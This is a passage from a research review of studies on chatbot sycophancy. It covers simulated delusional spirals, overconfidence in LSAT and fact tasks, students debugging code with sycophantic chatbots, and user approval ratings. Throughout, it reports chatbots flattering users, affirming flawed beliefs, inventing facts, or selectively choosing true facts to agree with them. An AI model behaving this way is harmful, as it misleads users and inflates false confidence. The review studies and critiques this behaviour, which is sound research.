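Participants took a median of 5.4 minutes, received $1.10, and had no reason to care about the rule afterwards. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that beliefs about politics or social life may respond differently. Such beliefs may be harder to change, but people seldom get evidence about a marriage or a business plan that is as decisive as the example 18-4-10.

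### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Three rounds are too few to show whether a small excess of confidence would keep growing. Earlier in 2026, Chandra and colleagues used a computer simulation to ask whether even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a false belief. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) follows up that simulation.

In the simulation, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot reports one of two available facts, such as a news headline. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be reversed. Each fact she hears therefore multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5.

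The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that in a given round the chatbot gives the reply that best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. In the remaining rounds, it reports one of the two true facts at random. A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. For a user who trusts the chatbot, this happens once she has heard 12 more facts for danger than for safety, which makes the odds of danger about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²) in her estimate.

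The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of the conversations at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines and the user ends up certain of whichever opinion she expressed first. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero, so sycophancy did harm beyond that of inaccuracy alone.

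### Only true facts, or a warned user

The researchers then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, though it could still choose which of the two true facts to report. Spirals became less common but still increased with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1 upward.

Only 40% of the facts suggest that vaccines are dangerous, but when the chatbot can choose between two, at least one does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot therefore gives a user who says vaccines are dangerous a supporting fact in 64% of rounds. She assumes each fact was picked at random, so her confidence tends to rise. A fact-checker would find no errors in the transcript. Costello, Pennycook and Rand needed to check the accuracy of their chatbot's claims about conspiracy theories, but a similar check could not detect this kind of selection.

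In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates π from its replies while updating her belief about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, occurring in less than about 2% of conversations at every value of π. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the replies matched her opinions so often that she noticed and stopped trusting them.

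Even with both protections, a truthful chatbot and an informed user, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was 0.2 or higher. Informed users were more vulnerable to the truthful sycophantic chatbot than to the one that invented facts, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

It is unclear how often real chatbots behave like this. In SycEval, a test in which a challenger disputes a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, models changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases, according to the figures that Batista and Griffiths cite. *PARROT* (2025) puts the test's overall sycophancy rate near 58%, but *FIGS* (2026) explains that SycEval counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, even when a model corrects its own mistake. Neither percentage measures π, which concerns how a chatbot selects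 evidence over a whole conversation. Still, a rate of 14.7% would be enough to make spirals more common in the simulation.

Ghosh and colleagues model the process differently. In their equations, sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's initial view once the level of sycophancy passes a critical threshold, and the user can settle into either of two opposed interpretations. Experiments that compare only a very agreeable chatbot with a neutral one can't show whether such a threshold exists, so researchers would need to test several levels of sycophancy.

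Real people may also make less use of a warning than the simulated user does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 participants discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The researchers varied only the banner above the chat. Participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was not human, or a warning about sycophancy, with or without a statement of its harms. The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how it influenced them. The researchers measured whether participants felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, so the result may not extend to factual questions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot's advice narrowed differences between people's choices, and they attribute this partly to users who already expect sycophancy and allow for it.

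### Measuring the evidence as well as the person

The derivation and the simulation show that excess confidence need not come from a defect in the person. Someone could pass every test of hasty reasoning, score well on the Beck scale, and still become far too sure of something because of how a chatbot selected its examples. Studies that look for harm only in people prone to delusions would miss such cases. The models don't show that real people reason by Bayes' rule, however. A participant whose confidence rises after a confirming example may be updating correctly from a mistaken assumption, or may just enjoy being right.

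Researchers therefore need a record of the evidence each person saw and how the chatbot chose it. They should also ask participants how they think the chatbot chose its examples, or explain the selection to a random half of them. If the explanation removes the excess confidence, the cause was misplaced trust. If people understand the explanation and remain just as sure, the cause is more likely how they weigh evidence.

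Measuring both confidence and discovery avoids errors that either measure would produce alone. The random chatbot would look harmful if only confidence were measured, because its users' confidence fell by 57 points. Measuring only discovery would show no significant difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, even though their users' confidence moved in opposite directions. Because each person gives only one right or wrong answer, the two measures can show that a group is overconfident, but calculating an individual's calibration score requires many questions.

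One more round could also test self-correction. After the third rating, everyone would see the same decisive example, such as 18-4-10, and then guess and rate again. Wason's students often kept testing a rule after he had told them it was wrong. If people who had used the confirming chatbot kept a refuted guess more often than the others, the chatbot would have made them harder to correct as well as more confident.

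## Judging one's own performance: reasoning tests taken with a chatbot

A test with many questions, unlike a single puzzle, lets researchers compare each person's score with their own estimate of it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems based on the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each problem appeared beside a chat window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send at least one message before answering. The paper is now titled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*.

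Participants solved 12.98 problems on average and thought they had solved 16.50. The researchers compared them with another team's sample of 3,543 people, who averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. ChatGPT therefore seemed to add about three and a half correct answers, and its users overestimated their scores by about the same amount. In a statistical model that separated bias from random error, the ChatGPT users' bias was about twice that of the earlier sample.

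People in two separate studies may differ in many ways besides their use of ChatGPT, so the researchers ran another experiment that included its own no-AI group. They also promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so the overestimate hardly changed. In the statistical model, ChatGPT users were no longer more biased either. The comparison is less secure because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the no-AI group but only 5 of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too fast. If the people who rushed were guessing, including them would probably have made the no-AI group's overestimate larger.

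The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is a causal claim that the experiment with a no-AI group does not support. Participants in that experiment overestimated their scores whether or not they used ChatGPT.

In the announcement, one of the researchers also says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants had rated their own knowledge of AI on 31 items. In the two experiments, self-rated technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.21 and 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical use of AI were weaker, between 0.05 and 0.14. Since the no-AI group did not fill in this questionnaire, we can't tell whether using ChatGPT contributed to the link. People who overrate their technical knowledge may also overestimate their test scores,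 whether or not they use AI.

### Overconfidence, the Brier score and sensitivity

After each problem, participants also rated their confidence in their answer. Decision researchers score such ratings in several ways. The simplest measure is overconfidence, used earlier for the number puzzle. A person who is 90% sure of every answer and gets 60% right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. This person has a gap of 0.1 on each right answer and 0.9 on each wrong one:

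- Saying 90% every time: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33
- Saying 60% every time: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, however many answers are right.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how much more confident a person is in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The four imaginary people below each get six answers right and four wrong.

| Person | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overconfidence | Brier score |
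|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| Ben | 100% | 75% | 30 points | 0.23 |
| Carla | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Dev | 80% | 30% | 0 | 0.06 |

Carla and Dev both have an average confidence of 60%, so neither is overconfident. But Dev has a good idea of which answers to check again, and Carla has none. If using a chatbot made Dev's ratings look like Carla's, his overconfidence would stay at zero while his sensitivity disappeared. This could happen if the chatbot explained its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so that he couldn't tell which problems had been difficult.

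Fernandes and colleagues found little sign that using ChatGPT made people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. With ChatGPT, confidence averaged 86 on right answers and 83 on wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 without it. A common measure of this sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means no sensitivity. It averaged 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, which is poor in both groups.

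### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

An experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a language model can add to overconfidence. The analysis included 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning about facts. Participants stated the probability that each answer was right, under a payment rule that made it in their interest to be honest, and could then revise both the answer and the probability. The researchers randomly assigned them to see nothing new before revising, a language model's answer, or the model's answer and its stated confidence.

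| What people saw before revising | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 |

The model's answers made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Relative to the control group, overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. In the control group, a second look at the questions added less than a point.

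Much of the problem came from answers that the models gave with lower stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% were right only about half the time. They did not improve people's accuracy, but they raised overconfidence by 13 points, or 16 when people could see the model's confidence. People who believed a stated confidence of 85% were making the mistake described earlier of reasoning correctly but overrating the source.

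Participants saw a one-line verdict and had no conversation with the model, so the experiment measures the effect of an answer alone. It doesn't show what flattery or a long explanation would add.

### Hard questions and better scores

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. One reason is that their confidence varies less than the difficulty does. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer is overconfident by 20 points on a test where half of their answers are right, and underconfident by 15 points on a test where 85% are right. A chatbot that supplies correct answers in effect makes a test easier, so it may reduce overconfidence without making anyone a better judge of their own answers.

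This may have happened in the LSAT experiment. The averages that Fernandes and colleagues report imply a mean confidence of about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without it. Participants got 67% of answers right with ChatGPT and 49% without it. By this measure, overconfidence was about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without, which looks like an improvement.

A fairer comparison would be with people who got two-thirds of their answers right unaided. In a separate sample, Sun and colleagues found that such people were overconfident by only 4 points. If the same were true of LSAT problems, ChatGPT would have added about 14 points of overconfidence that the raw comparison does not show. The two tests are too different to establish this. Sun and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and had people state probabilities, whereas the LSAT problems had five options and a confidence slider that ran from "unsure"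 to "certain", so a rating of 75 did not necessarily mean 75%. Researchers could address the problem by giving the no-AI group easier questions, so that both groups get about the same number right.

The Brier score can hide worse calibration too, because it also improves with accuracy. Suppose a man working alone gets half his answers right and is 60% sure of each. He is overconfident by 10 points, with a Brier score of 0.26. With a chatbot he gets 80% right and is 100% sure of each. His overconfidence has doubled to 20 points, but his Brier score has improved to 0.20.

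A follow-up experiment found the opposite pattern, with overconfidence growing because scores fell. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten LSAT problems with an AI system that showed only its answer, its full reasoning or a summary of its reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning were overconfident by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for those who saw only answers. Average confidence was about 81% in both groups, but people got 55% of the problems right with the full reasoning and 62% with only answers. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the formats. The average Brier score in all three groups was between 0.29 and 0.34, worse than the 0.25 people would have scored by giving their confidence as 50% every time.

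The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of this overconfidence the AI caused. The researchers also deliberately picked a set of ten problems on which the AI got only five right, so anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would be overconfident on them.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the AI used in the study nearly always got them wrong. In one of their five experiments, average confidence was 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among those who could consult it, but only 10% of answers were right with AI, compared with 28% without. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 2 points without AI and 66 with it. These figures show how readily people will follow a wrong answer, but they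 greatly overstate how overconfident chatbot users are in general. Being 76% sure of a chatbot's answer may be reasonable if the chatbot is usually right, and the experimenters chose questions it usually got wrong. To estimate the typical effect, researchers need questions like the ones people actually ask.

Marcoccia and colleagues mainly measured how often people declined to answer, which doesn't require anyone to rate their confidence. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3% of the time. A later experiment paid ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one. These stakes raised the rate among people with AI only a little, from 2% to 8%, while people without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41% of the time.

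### One's own score and the joint score

In the LSAT experiments, the researchers asked ChatGPT users how many problems they had solved "using the AI". Their answers depend on what they think of ChatGPT as well as of themselves. After the first experiment, participants guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 in the researchers' tests. They overrated it by about four problems, slightly more than they overrated their joint score with it.

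The researchers also asked participants how many problems they would solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test. That may well be too high, since people working without AI solved fewer than ten, but using ChatGPT did not noticeably raise it. Yet *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites the study as evidence that chatbots inflate users' confidence in their own ability.

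Learning that ChatGPT gets about a third of these problems wrong could help someone who overrates it correct their estimate, but it would do little for someone who had come to believe that they were a brilliant logician. Studies of belief distortion should therefore have participants separately estimate their score with the chatbot, the chatbot's score alone and their own unaided score.

### A test without the chatbot

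All of these measures describe people who had AI help available or had just used it, so they can't show whether people judge their own answers differently once the help is gone. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to practise with or without a chatbot, then give everyone the same test without one and ask for confidence ratings again. If those who had practised with the chatbot remained more overconfident than the others, or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, the chatbot would have changed a habit of mind. If the groups no longer differed, the effect would probably be confined to periods of use, though it could still be harmful because many people use chatbots every day.

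Loss of skill can complicate such a test. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment in which students did 48% better in mathematics practice with ChatGPT but 17% worse in later exams than a control group. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the students with unrestricted access did not recognise this decline. If a student's score drops from 60% to 50% and she remains 70% sure of her answers, her overconfidence doubles from 10 to 20 points, though her confidence has not changed. Failing to notice a loss is a different problem from being persuaded by a chatbot that she is clever, and reporting confidence and accuracy separately would distinguish the two. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Is AI making us stupid?* that handing work to AI can erode particular skills, while basic cognitive abilities may be more resilient. It is unclear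 whether self-assessment is more like a particular skill or a basic ability.

Maier and colleagues' own experiment comes close to the required design. They had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, either alone or with an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Everyone then took a test without AI. During practice, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. They did better than people without the feedback on both main outcomes, requesting fewer complete answers and scoring higher on the test. These results concern skill, not self-judgement. Comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy on the final test would show whether practising with the assistant also changed how people judge their own answers.

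A more demanding trial would last several weeks and test participants without the chatbot at the start, at the end and at a later follow-up. It would also include kinds of problems that participants had not practised, because a change that appeared only on fractions would be weak evidence of how people judge their own reasoning elsewhere.

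## Correcting a wrong belief: novices solving problems with a chatbot

Being too sure of a wrong answer does less harm if the person soon corrects it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tracked the individual beliefs of 24 undergraduates through a session with a chatbot to see which beliefs they gave up. The students knew the basics of machine learning.

Each student received two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted whether a person had a high income, and the other predicted the quality of a wine. In the wine program, for example, one measurement was on a scale about a million times larger than another. Students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other, in varying order. Before each session, they wrote down what they thought was wrong, and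 the researchers encouraged them to start from these guesses when asking for help.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another language model compiled using the solutions. The highly sycophantic chatbot was also instructed to affirm the student's beliefs "even if they are flawed" and never to suggest alternatives. The other had no such instructions, and the list made it more corrective than GPT-4.1 would normally be. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two may therefore exaggerate the effect of sycophancy.

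Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program, such as "The training dataset has outliers," from −100 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). Six of the 12 were true for each program. The researchers reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so a positive number always meant a correct belief. They averaged the 12 ratings to get each student's confidence-weighted accuracy. They also counted how many of the 12 beliefs were correct, regardless of the student's confidence.

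### What the students learned

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance on new data, compared with 5% with the highly sycophantic one. They spent 3% of their time acting on bad advice with the less sycophantic chatbot and 47% with the highly sycophantic one. Confidence-weighted accuracy rose significantly only with the less sycophantic chatbot, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

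In the researchers' statistical model, sycophancy lowered confidence-weighted accuracy by 21.6 points, but this is probably not the average for all students. The model has a separate term for heavy users of chatbots, which offsets 17.2 of those points. If light users were the reference group, as is usual in such models, sycophancy lowered their scores by about 22 points and those of heavy users by only about 4. Most of the students (15 of 24) used chatbots daily. The difference between light and heavy users is uncertain in such a small sample.

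Bo and colleagues describe a higher confidence-weighted score as better calibration, but overconfidence can also raise the score. Suppose two students are each right about 9 of the 12 statements. One answers every question with full confidence and scores 50. The other gives every answer a confidence of 50, halfway between unsure and certain, and scores 25. The second student is better calibrated, because a confidence of 50 amounts to being 75% sure, and three-quarters of the answers are right.

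The paper also says that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. Average ratings of students' initially wrong beliefs improved with the less sycophantic chatbot and did not change significantly with the more sycophantic one. The second result shows a failure to correct mistakes, but reinforcement would mean that students became surer of them. A control group working without a chatbot for 15 minutes would help, because students might have corrected some mistakes on their own, in which case the sycophantic chatbot held them back.

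Some students kept a wrong belief even after hearing the objection. One told the less sycophantic chatbot that the income program used only six features and so could not be overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The chatbot corrected this directly, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, partly because it had called overfitting a problem.

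### 576 ratings from 24 people

In an appendix, Bo and colleagues sort the beliefs by how they changed. They classify each belief as wrong (rated below 0), neutral (0) or correct (above 0) before and after the session, which gives nine possible transitions. The pattern of transitions differed significantly between the two chatbots (χ²(8, N = 576) = 21.79, p = 0.005), mainly because the less sycophantic one moved more wrong beliefs to neutral or correct.

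The 576 are beliefs (24 students × 12 statements × 2 chatbots), each rated before and after a session. A chi-square test compares the observed counts with those expected if the chatbot made no difference, and it assumes that each belief counted is independent of the others. Beliefs from one student's session are unlikely to be independent. For example, a student who spends the whole session on one irrelevant fix has little reason to revise any of the other 11 beliefs.

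A standard rough correction divides the chi-square value by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 12 ratings per session and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.1. The chi-square value falls from 21.79 to 10.4, and p rises from 0.005 to about 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.04 would raise p above 0.05. The true correction may be smaller because each student used both chatbots, so any habit that affected both sessions equally would partly cancel out.

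The chi-square test also covers all nine transitions at once, so a chance difference in how many beliefs were wrong at the start would increase the test statistic. A better analysis would calculate the share of wrong beliefs each student gave up with each chatbot, then compare the 24 pairs of shares. The researchers did use students as the units when they analyzed average confidence in initially wrong beliefs, and they found a significant improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.028). So the evidence that students corrected mistakes with that chatbot doesn't depend on the chi-square test.

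### The share of wrong beliefs given up

We can use the transition table to measure self-correction as the share of initially wrong beliefs that are neutral or correct at the end. Average accuracy can't replace this measure, as the invented figures below show. Each group starts with 100 beliefs, 60 correct and 40 wrong.

| Group | Wrong beliefs given up | Correct beliefs lost | Correct at the end | Self-correction |
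|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, all now correct | 0 | 65 | 12.5% |
| B | 20, all now correct | 15 | 65 | 50% |
| C | 20, all now neutral | 0 | 60 | 50% |

Groups A and B finished with the same accuracy, but people in group B gave up four times as many mistaken beliefs. They also gave up a quarter of their correct beliefs, perhaps because they changed their minds too easily, so a study should report that share too. People in group C gave up half of their mistaken beliefs without settling on the right answer, so a count of correct beliefs would show no progress. Something similar may explain why the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots in the experiment.

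The cut-off at zero is a problem because ratings vary slightly by chance. A student who answers −5 before the session and 5 afterwards may not have reconsidered anything, and beliefs selected for being wrong will on average look somewhat more accurate the second time. Researchers could count only beliefs that started at, say, −30 or lower. A control group would show how many of these beliefs people drop without any help.

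A low rate of self-correction also has several possible causes. The chatbot may have withheld the contrary evidence, as the confirming chatbot did in the number-rule experiment, or the person may have avoided the evidence or seen it without changing their mind. Researchers could distinguish these causes by adding a step to the test suggested for that experiment. Before showing everyone the decisive evidence, they would record who chooses to look at it. In the debugging task, that evidence could be the program's performance with and without the student's favourite fix.

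### Laboratory tests of revision

Psychologists who study delusions have long used tests of this kind. In the bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) task, people rate the plausibility of several explanations of a situation as they learn more about it. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, gives the example of Jenny, who can't fall asleep. She might be nervous about an exam, worried about her ill mother or excited about Christmas morning. Participants then learn that she can't wait for morning, which makes the exam a poor explanation and Christmas a good one. Someone who lowers the exam's rating from 8 out of 10 to 7, rather than to 2, has barely revised their view.

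Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017), in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, combined eight studies that used this task. People with schizophrenia who currently had delusions showed more of the bias than those who did not. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, rated the evidence from such meta-analyses for this bias as poor to moderate at best, because the samples were small and the estimates imprecise. *COVID-19 conspiracy ideation is associated with the delusion proneness trait* (2022) used an online version of the task in the general population and reported a link between conspiracy beliefs and resistance to updating.

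The task may measure how people use evidence in general, not only unwelcome evidence. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes an analysis in which patients with current delusions rated refuted explanations higher, and confirmed ones lower, than others did. They seemed to have trouble using both kinds of evidence. A chatbot study would therefore need to score responses to both, since an agreeable chatbot might affect only how people treat evidence against their own view.

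One common score leaves out people's first rating of the misleading explanations. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* adds the average rating of the absurd explanations to the final rating of the misleading ones. Someone who rates the exam at 3 throughout does better on this score than someone who goes from 10 to 4, although only the second person had a strong belief to give up. The drop from the first rating to the last is a closer measure of self-correction.

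It is unclear how stable BADE scores are when people retake the test. Participants who have learned that the obvious explanation is usually wrong may distrust it from the start the next time, so a trial needs new scenarios at each session. The full version has 30 scenarios, enough for five sets of six, the number used in the short version. In six of the 30, the right explanation is apparent from the first statement, and including at least one of these in every set would make the pattern harder to guess.

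The beads task measures how hastily people decide. In the version that *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* describes, one jar holds 85% orange beads and 15% black ones, and another holds the reverse. Participants see beads from one jar, one at a time, and may name the jar or ask for another bead. Researchers often classify a decision after one or two beads as an extreme case of jumping to conclusions. But two orange beads already make the mostly orange jar 97% likely (0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²)), so someone who stops there and says they are 97% sure is not overconfident and just wants less evidence before deciding.

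People with psychosis decide sooner than healthy people. Samson and colleagues report a medium-sized difference, based on moderate-quality evidence. In the general population, the link between deciding early and delusion-like beliefs is weak or absent. *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task*, a meta-analysis of 2,238 people from clinical and non-clinical samples, found a correlation of −0.10 between such beliefs and the number of beads requested. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), with 7,604 people, found no meaningful relationship, although the subgroup with current delusions decided sooner than the general population.

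Part of the problem may be that the beads task is unreliable. In *Towards a reliable repeated-measures beads task for assessing the jumping to conclusions*, McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2018) had 212 healthy people repeat the task ten times and concluded that the standard version may not be reliable over repeated use. Mixing in other bead sequences and discarding the first trial both helped. In *Jumping to conclusions in the less-delusion-prone*, McLean, Balzan and Mattiske (2020) used the improved version and report that healthy people who were more prone to delusions asked for more beads, the opposite of the usual prediction.

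Other tests of information gathering can be very stable. In *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs* (2023), the number of draws people made had a retest reliability of 0.92 over seven days, where 1 is perfect. But similar tests may not measure the same thing. In *Beads task vs box task*, 100 people took the beads task and a simpler test with boxes, and their results on the two did not correlate. The beads task is also poorly suited to measuring self-correction because it ends as soon as the person commits to an answer. It could still show whether people who have used an agreeable chatbot settle on answers sooner.

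A third kind of test lets people decide whether to see more evidence. In *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy* (Zhao, Deng and Cannon, 2024), participants interpreted social scenes from pictures that gradually became clearer, and they could skip the later pictures. Positive schizotypy is a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions, which people can have without being ill. People with more of it revised their interpretations less, but they looked at the further evidence about as much as others did. Avoiding evidence and failing to use it are therefore separate problems, at least in this group. It is unclear whether people with clinical delusions would show the same pattern, or how reliable the skipping measure is on retest.

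Skipping suits chatbot research because users make a similar choice every day when they decide whether to check an answer. But the pictures contain evidence both for and against a person's first impression, so skipping them is not necessarily avoidance of contrary evidence. To study that avoidance, researchers would have to label each item in advance as likely to support or challenge the person's view. They would also have to offer many such choices, because a single choice is a very noisy measure.

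### Asking people how open-minded they are

Questionnaires, such as the measure of intellectual humility in the three-week trial, are far easier to repeat. Scales of open-minded thinking measure how strongly respondents agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. The Davos Assessment of Cognitive Biases Scale covers haste in the same way, with statements such as "I don't need to consider alternatives when making a decision" (quoted in *Relationships between cognitive biases, decision-making, and delusions*).

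In people with schizophrenia, scores on the scale's questions about haste are associated with performance on the beads task, which gives those questions some support. In healthy people, Samson and colleagues found at most small associations between self-reported haste or inflexibility and psychotic-like experiences, and rated the evidence as poor.

Like the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, these scales rely on people's knowledge of their own thinking. Someone can sincerely believe that everyone should weigh contrary evidence and still dismiss evidence against their own business plan. An agreeable chatbot might even raise scores by praising the user's open mind. In the debugging experiment, 17 of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than the other, and some who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. People who don't notice a chatbot's sycophancy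 may also be unaware of how it affects them.

Self-reports are still worth collecting because a laboratory task covers only a few minutes of artificial problems. If a trial found that people gave up fewer wrong beliefs but their humility scores stayed the same, researchers would know that the questionnaire had failed to detect the change. If only the scores changed, people might just be describing themselves differently.

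### What satisfied users can tell researchers

The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they made almost no progress with the more sycophantic one. They rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and rated their program's improvement and their own engagement higher after using it. These three differences would not remain statistically significant after correcting for testing eight questions. It makes sense, though, that students could judge their progress better than they judged the chatbot, because the program displayed its performance on the screen.

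In everyday tasks, users may prefer the less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one unmodified and three with instructions they call objective, soft-sycophantic and hard-sycophantic. They measured each version's accuracy on a set of questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. The ratings in the table are averages out of 5 from these discussions.

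| Measure | Objective version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% (unmodified), 8.7% (hard-sycophantic) |
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (hard-sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (unmodified) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (unmodified) |

The objective version scored significantly lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three, and lower on trust than the unmodified version. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the unmodified version, which was already fairly agreeable. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions when users applied no pressure, so the instructions changed how the model handled disagreement more than they changed its ability to answer questions.

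These results don't show that people knowingly chose a less accurate chatbot, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate test questions and the policy discussions had no right answers. The objective version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the unmodified one. The overall difference among the four versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People may have lost confidence because they took a good objection seriously, or only because they found the conversation unpleasant, and the ratings can't distinguish the two. If researchers counted satisfaction as a benefit and lost confidence as a harm, they would rank the objective version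 last on both, even if it had been the only one to give people a good reason to reconsider.

Another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, asked for feedback at least twice and revised the draft themselves. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version each person had used. People added about 15 words with the objective version and 7 with the soft-sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. So neither low approval of blunt advice nor high approval of agreeable advice shows that the advice produced better work.

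Researchers who ask users whether a chatbot served them well should treat the answers as a measure of how the conversation felt to them. To find out whether the chatbot helped, researchers need a result that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of it, such as a working program or the share of mistaken beliefs the user gave up. They can then ask users to predict that result and measure how far off the predictions are.

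## Thirty decisions with a no-chat control group

People's decisions are another outcome that doesn't depend on how much they liked the chatbot. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann studied the decisions of 1,510 Americans from Prolific. Each person did ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30, many of them standard problems in experimental economics. In one, people have $3 and choose how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount will probably double on the way. In others, they estimate a tax bill, split $1,000 between savings and shares, or say how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Real money depended on most of the choices.

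Before each decision, people stated only which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". The researchers had randomly assigned each task to one of three conditions:

- no chat, in which the person went straight to the decision
- an ordinary chatbot, with instructions meant to imitate the style of ChatGPT
- a more sycophantic chatbot, with an added instruction to help the person "feel confident in the way they're leaning"

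Each participant completed three or four tasks in each of the three conditions. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The experiment produced about 10,000 conversations, which averaged three minutes.

### The gap between opposite leanings

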